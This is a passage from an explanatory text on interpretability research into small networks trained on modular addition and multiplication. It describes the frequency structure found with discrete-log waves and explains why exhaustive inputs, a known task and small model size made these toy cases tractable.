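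*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied modular multiplication. Earlier work had found that networks seemed to need every frequency for it, which suggested a much less interpretable method. The paper argues that this was an artefact of using waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With waves that follow these exponents, only a few frequencies remained and the units fell into clear groups. A researcher using only the waves suited to addition would have concluded that the same activations had no simple structure.

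### Conditions that made these cases tractable

Stander and colleagues list several advantages they had over anyone studying a real-world model. They could run the network on every input, they knew exactly what it was supposed to compute, and it was small.

Having every input makes the results complete. It is also necessary for computing a Fourier transform over all pairs and for measuring the true error against which Yip and colleagues judged their bound. It also removes the problem that misled the reader of three data points on a line, because there is no untried input left that could break the pattern.

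Researchers knew where to look because they knew the task. Mathematicians had already worked out which waves suit addition and which representations suit rearrangements, so researchers could recognise them in a network. Even with this theory, they began with the wrong waves for multiplication. Nobody has a comparable theory of which word should follow "The bridge out of Marin is the".

The small size made it practical to inspect every unit and to train a hundred or more networks from different starting points. This mattered because networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different representations, and different numbers of them, as Chughtai and colleagues found. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes a similar spread in earlier work on addition, where some feed-forward networks used about half as many frequencies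 as there were numbers, while transformers used far fewer. An explanation found in one network therefore has to be checked in the next, even when the task is fully specified.
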